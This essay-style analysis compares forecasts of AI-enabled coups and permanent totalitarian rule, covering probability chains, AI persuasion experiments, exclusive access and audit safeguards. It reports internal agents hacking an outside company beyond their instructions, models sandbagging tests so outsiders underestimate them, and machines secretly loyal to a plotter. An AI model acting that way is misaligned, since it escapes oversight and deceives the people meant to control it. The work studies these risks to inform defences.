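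Clare's revised estimate works out at 0.0031% a year, close to Caplan's 0.0051%. The older 80,000 Hours profile called the risk of perpetual totalitarianism "much lower" than Caplan's 5%, but that 5% covers a thousand years. At a constant hazard it implies 0.5% per century, compared with Clare's 0.3%. If the whole 5% fell in the next hundred years, however, Caplan's estimate for that century would be 16 times Clare's. AI is a reason to expect most of the risk early, but Caplan did not say how he would spread it.

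Caplan also counts a regime as lasting if it survives for a thousand years, while Clare means one that rules indefinitely. A regime with a hazard of 0.1% a year has a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand, so it could meet Caplan's definition but would almost certainly not meet Clare's.

### Part of the future instead of all of it

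David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann about malevolent leaders, thought Clare's original figure missed a more likely outcome. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but he gave a probability of perhaps more than 1% that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. He said he had not thought about the number much. He also gave no period, so converting it to an annual hazard requires assuming one. Over a century, 1% would be 0.01% a year, about three times Clare's revised figure.

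One of his reasons applies directly to Clare's estimate of the chance of success. Clare expected other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. If this raised the chance of success from 5% to 10%, Clare's total would double to 0.6%. Such an alliance may not hold, though, because the present one has no shared ideology and the victors of the Second World War split into rival blocs soon after defeating Germany.

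Althaus also pointed out that autocracies produce perhaps 20% to 25% of the world's output. If the present division of power froze, they might keep a similar share of the future without any conquest or seizure of power. Clare's article includes this case, as "one country is lost", but his calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which would exclude most such cases.

Leaving out world domination makes a large difference. If there is a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, as Clare estimates, Althaus's 1% requires only a 4% chance that, given such technology, at least one major autocracy uses it to last indefinitely and causes suffering on that scale. His third reason, that religious or political fanatics may want to punish their enemies and may use AI to avoid changing their minds, bears mainly on the suffering and would hardly change the probability of entrenchment.

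### How far the events differ

| Estimate | Event | Chance and period | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, with AI | AI-enabled coup in the United States | About 10% in 30 years | 0.35% |
| Davidson, without AI | Coup in the United States from political trends | About 2% in 30 years | 0.067% |
| Althaus | Totalitarian or fanatical regime holds a substantial part of the future | Perhaps over 1%, no period | Over 0.01% if the period is a century |
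| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years | 5% in 1,000 years | 0.0051% |
| Clare, revised | Ruler gains a decisive advantage and entrenches indefinitely | 0.3% in about a century | 0.0031% |

Davidson's hazard with AI is about 112 times Clare's, and different views about how much AI helps plotters can account for only a small part of this gap. Even if Clare accepted Davidson's 2% as the baseline and thought, implausibly, that AI had no effect on the risk of an American coup, that would explain only a factor of 5.2. The remaining factor of about 21 would have to come from the difference between a coup in one country and permanent rule over its rivals.

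The two estimates are also compatible. If American coups have Davidson's 10% probability and account for all of Clare's 0.3%, about 3% of them would have to end in permanent domination. That fraction would be smaller if rulers elsewhere could also achieve permanent domination, or if the danger continued after Davidson's 30 years.

Davidson gave reasons to think the fraction is not negligible. He told Filan that a democratic America probably wouldn't dominate the world, because many of its political groups are committed to trade and good relations with other countries, and its companies compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices and could set foreign policy alone. In the interview with Docker, Davidson described an America far ahead in AI that stages coups in other countries, for instance by selling India systems secretly loyal to American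 interests. In that scenario, an American coup would also raise the hazard in other countries.

The table leaves out some ways of losing control. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional company, Apex AI, that helps run a government council directing American AI development. By 2035, its executives are powerful enough to seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. A forecaster who wants to add gradual cases like this to Davidson's 10% should first define the boundary between the two categories.

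### Whether long chains understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps gives the right answer if the forecaster estimates each one assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. If the forecaster estimates each step separately, and some unknown fact would make all of them more likely, the answer is too low.

Suppose AI is equally likely to favour rulers strongly or to hardly help them. If it favours them, there is a 45% chance that entrenchment is possible, a 45% chance that somebody then attempts it and a 9% chance that the attempt succeeds. If it doesn't, the chances are 5%, 5% and 1%. The averages are Clare's 25%, 25% and 5%, which multiply to 0.31%. But the probability of successful entrenchment is 1.8% in the first case and almost zero in the second, which averages to 0.91%, about three times as high. A forecaster who learns that entrenchment is possible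 should be 90% sure that AI favours rulers, and so should raise the chance of an attempt from 25% to 41%. If somebody then makes an attempt, the forecaster should raise the chance of success from 5% to about 9%. Clare states that his 5% assumes that entrenchment is possible and that somebody tries, so he may have made part of this correction already.

A single chain also allows for only one attempt. If three rulers tried during the century, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 14%, and Clare's total would rise to 0.9%. But a failed attempt would probably make other countries more wary, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed.

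The 25% chance that anybody tries may be too low. About 35 countries, a fifth of the world's total, are closed autocracies, where citizens don't elect their leaders. If their rulers decided independently, a 25% chance of at least one attempt would mean each had less than a 1% chance of trying over a century. Most of them will never control leading AI, but if ten did and each had a 10% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be 65%.

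The number of steps can also bias the result. A forecaster who divides an event into ten steps and cautiously gives each an 80% probability gets a total of 11%. If each step were really 95% likely, the total would be 60%. Few people like to assign 95% to a claim about the future, so a long list of steps tends to produce a low estimate whatever the subject. Clare's chain has only three steps, which leaves less room for this error.

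Chains can also overstate the risk by omitting a necessary step. Clare's chain has no separate step for whether the AI obeys the ruler who relies on it. If he did not already count disobedience among the technical problems, and the chance of obedience is 50%, his total should fall to 0.16%.

The upward corrections assume that AI favours rulers either strongly or hardly at all, and that there are three attempts instead of one. Together they give about 2.5%, so the corrected range for Clare's event is roughly 0.16% to 2.5% per century. Even the top of that range is only about a fourteenth of Davidson's figure for a coup in the United States, so the difference between the two events matters more than any error in the multiplication.

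## Weighing lost dependence against other causes

Davidson's 10% covers every way AI might help somebody take over the United States, so the fivefold increase it implies can't all come from rulers needing fewer people. AI could also raise the risk by giving one group far better systems than everyone else, by persuading people more effectively than humans can, or by causing upheaval. It could lower the risk by helping the people who resist. A forecaster has to judge the size of each effect and combine them without double counting.

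### Exclusive access to stronger AI

Forethought uses *exclusive access* to mean that a few people control AI much stronger than anything their opponents have for weapons design, planning, persuasion or hacking. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists a similar condition, "asymmetric software access", among the main ways AI could concentrate power. A plotter with this advantage might win even while the army and ministries were still staffed entirely by humans, because he could outwit the people who refused to help him.

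His advantage would depend on how far one developer could pull ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that AI could speed up its own development. Progress accelerates if the return to research effort, r, is above 1, because each advance then adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the work, AI would progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. A rival three months behind would then lag by up to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

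Those estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. The capabilities a plotter wants may also arrive at different times. Davidson told Filan that he expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, because it is hard to check during training whether a political plan worked. A company could therefore have superhuman AI hackers for some time before it had a superhuman political strategist.

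Chan and colleagues also describe an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, coordinated through an improvised message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that AI inside a company can already break into another organisation's systems, but also that the company can't yet rely on its AI to stay within its instructions, as a plotter would need to.

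Forethought expects access to narrow within companies as well as between them. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted model on grounds of productivity and instruct it to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. A president would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get the same access.

Whoever has the best AI still has to turn that advantage into control of a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a claim of lasting disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Exclusive access to the best AI clearly raises the risk of a seizure of power, but there is no historical case from which to estimate by how much.

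### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy questions. The debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, professional canvassers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21.

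AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

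How much this fading matters depends on the kind of seizure. A plotter needs officers to believe for only one night that his coup has already won. An elected leader who dismantles the courts over several years would have to keep persuading the same voters. Both tasks are harder than persuading the paid volunteers in the experiments, whose conversations had a median length of 14 minutes. Unlike the volunteers, an officer who changes sides also risks prison.

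Persuasive AI need not favour the leader, since his opponents could use it too. But if everyone used the same few models, the companies that built them could decide which positions they argue for. Persuasion therefore probably raises the risk of self-coups and, to a lesser extent, of seizures by company heads. A multiplier between 1 and 1.5 seems a reasonable guess for self-coups, and the multiplier for coups by officers should be close to 1.

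### Upheaval and emergency powers

Forethought expects AI to cause job losses, sharper rivalry between states and divisive new disputes, such as whether AI systems should have rights. It notes that researchers have linked such upheaval to both coups and democratic backsliding, but it gives no effect size. Treisman's estimate of the hazard to American democracy in the 1930s was about 180 times his recent one on the same measure, but turmoil was only part of the reason. American democracy survived the decade, so the estimate may have been too high.

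Upheaval would help sitting leaders most. A war or pandemic could let a president introduce AI under emergency powers, with little scrutiny of whom it obeys. He might also create the emergency himself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power.

Foreign rivals may shorten a usurper's rule, but they could also make seizures more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken, which scholars since Thucydides have regarded as a cause of war. That fear gives armies a reason to deploy systems before checking them properly.

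### Defenders, rival developers and rules

Widespread AI could help people resist. Chan and colleagues note that in digital fields such as cybersecurity, defence could move at the speed of AI, as attack does. But as Davidson objected, outsiders with good AI still can't command the army's robots. Defensive AI should therefore lower the hazard most while officials and soldiers can use it to check an order before carrying it out, and much less after machines have replaced them.

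Several competing developers are usually safer than one, but this depends on how the other developers' machines behave in a crisis. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's machines, and each has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. If a coup needs most of the army, at least two suppliers must be compromised, and the chance of that is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. If a third of the army is enough because the rest does nothing, the plotter needs only one compromised supplier, and the chance rises to 14%. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a government only if the loyal machines have instructions to resist.

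Rules about access raise a similar difficulty. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that restricting it for safety lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. As a compromise, Forethought proposes giving auditors, legislators from every major party and several government bodies access to dangerous capabilities that the public does not get.

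Audits could make hidden loyalties harder to plant. For example, developers could record a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and check later that nobody has altered it. But an auditor with much weaker AI than the developer might miss a loyalty planted during training. These audits also wouldn't stop a president who openly demands machines that obey him. Nobody has tested these safeguards against a real attempt to seize power. Forethought's best argument for them is that many powerful people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that can be removed could reduce the number of attempts.

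The people who control the systems may also refuse to misuse them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, draws absolute lines against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". A norm that 99% of officers accept can stop a coup that needs thousands of officers. But if any one of five executives could act alone, and each were as likely as an officer to accept the norm, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of them rejected it.

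### Combining the causes

Multiplying separate factors is correct only if the forecaster estimates each one given the others. Suppose machines loyal to a president would alone multiply the hazard of a self-coup by 5, and exclusive access alone would multiply it by 2. The product is 10, but the true joint factor could be higher or lower. Davidson says the most obvious use of exclusive access is to get advice on how to put loyal machines into the army. If each makes the other much more useful, the joint factor might be 20. If either would be enough for a seizure, having both adds little, and the joint factor might be 6. The forecaster should therefore estimate how much exclusive access adds in a country that already has loyal machines, which is a factor of 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

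A safeguard should reduce only the part of the hazard it affects. If hidden loyalties account for 30% of the risk and audits prevent 80% of them, the total falls by 24%, or by less if some plotters switch to another method.

Causes that share a trigger also need to be modelled together. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major crisis during the window, and that in a crisis rushed deployment triples the hazard and emergency powers triple it again. The hazard is then multiplied by an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. Treating the two causes as independent, each with a 20% chance of tripling the hazard, would give 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. Safeguards may depend on the same trigger. If they halved the hazard in calm times but lapsed in a crisis, the average factor would be 2.2, whereas halving 2.6 would give 1.3.

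### Averaging over whole models

When a forecaster doesn't know which of these causes will be strong, the safest method is to describe several complete scenarios, calculate the probability in each and average the results. In one scenario, AI might stay too weak to replace soldiers, or safeguards might cancel its effects. In another, AI might help plotters substantially against working defences. In a third, loyal machines, exclusive access and a crisis might occur together.

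The table applies this method to the five wealthy democracies considered earlier, over ten years, with a historical hazard of 0.033% a year in each. The weights are illustrative, and each multiplier m applies from the first day.

| Model | Weight | Chance of at least one seizure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (m = 1) | 40% | 1.7% | 0.7 points |
| Substantial help to plotters (m = 10) | 40% | 15% | 6.1 points |
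| Several strong causes together (m = 100) | 20% | 81% | 16.2 points |
| All models | 100% | | 23% |

About 16 of the 23 percentage points come from the model with the least weight. Averaging the multipliers first would give a multiplier of 24.4 and a probability of 33%. That is too high because a seizure is already likely under the third model, so raising the hazard further there adds little to the chance of at least one seizure.

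The total depends far more on the third model's weight than on its multiplier, m. Raising m from 100 to 200 increases the total only from 23% to 26%. Moving ten points of weight from the third model to the first lowers the total to 15%, and moving ten points the other way raises it to 31%. Two forecasters who agree on every historical rate in the calculation could therefore still differ by a factor of two because one thinks a world with extreme risk is three times as likely as the other does, and more research on past coups would do little to settle that disagreement.

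With m at 100, the third model gives a wealthy democracy a hazard of 3.3% a year, above the 2.4% annual rate at which the average dictatorship in Wright and colleagues' data fell to a rival autocratic group. A forecaster who finds it absurd that Canada or Germany could become less stable than a typical dictatorship should give the model much less than 20% of the weight. Dropping it and splitting the weight evenly between the other two gives 8.5%. A forecaster who thinks one person could soon command an automated army might not find it absurd.

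If the need for people falls steadily over the decade instead of disappearing on the first day, the same weights give about 16%. For one country over thirty years, with the full multipliers throughout, they give 17%, compared with the 10% Davidson gave for the United States in the interview transcribed by The Cognitive Revolution.

Years without a seizure would also shift the weights. If the multipliers applied from the start and ten years passed without a seizure, the third model's weight should fall from 20% to about 5%, while the second's would rise slightly to 44%. After three such years, the third would still have about 13%. Years in which armies and ministries still depend on people shouldn't count towards this test, since none of the models predicts much change while that dependence lasts.

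### Which cause matters more

Researchers disagree about whether lost dependence or exclusive access is the greater danger. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* points to lost dependence, arguing that AI gives power to those who control it by progressively replacing the need for humans. Davidson's comments to Filan mostly support this view. He thinks a head of state could carry out a coup with loyal machines alone, because the strategy is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser, but he finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without such machines.

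In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Davidson's co-author Rose Hadshar gives more weight to the second danger. She doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds would still work against a small group with a vast and very fast AI workforce, and thinks elections might stop mattering without any coup. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else, and they expect the automation of state functions to reduce the need for human support only "in the longer run". Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors, so the disagreement is partly about which danger comes first. 80,000 Hours reports that the experts it consulted also disagree about which dynamics matter most, and adds that wealth, seizures of power and control of information could reinforce one another.

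The two views predict that risk will rise in different places. If lost dependence matters more, the risk should rise in states that give one person command of automated forces, even if their opponents have equally good AI. The clearest test would be countries that import police drones and AI officials but have no leading AI company. Exclusive access could not easily explain a run of self-coups there, unless foreign suppliers were helping the leaders. If exclusive access matters more, the risk should rise first in the few countries with leading AI companies, before their armies are automated, and company heads should pose about as much risk as presidents.

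Seizures of power in rich democracies are too rare for a forecaster to wait for several, so earlier signs are more useful. One is the gap between the best AI inside a company and the best available to its rivals and the government. If that gap stays at a few months of progress even after AI does most AI research, exclusive access becomes less likely to decide who holds power. Another sign is whether soldiers and officials who receive unlawful orders from a leader with much better AI still manage to stop him.
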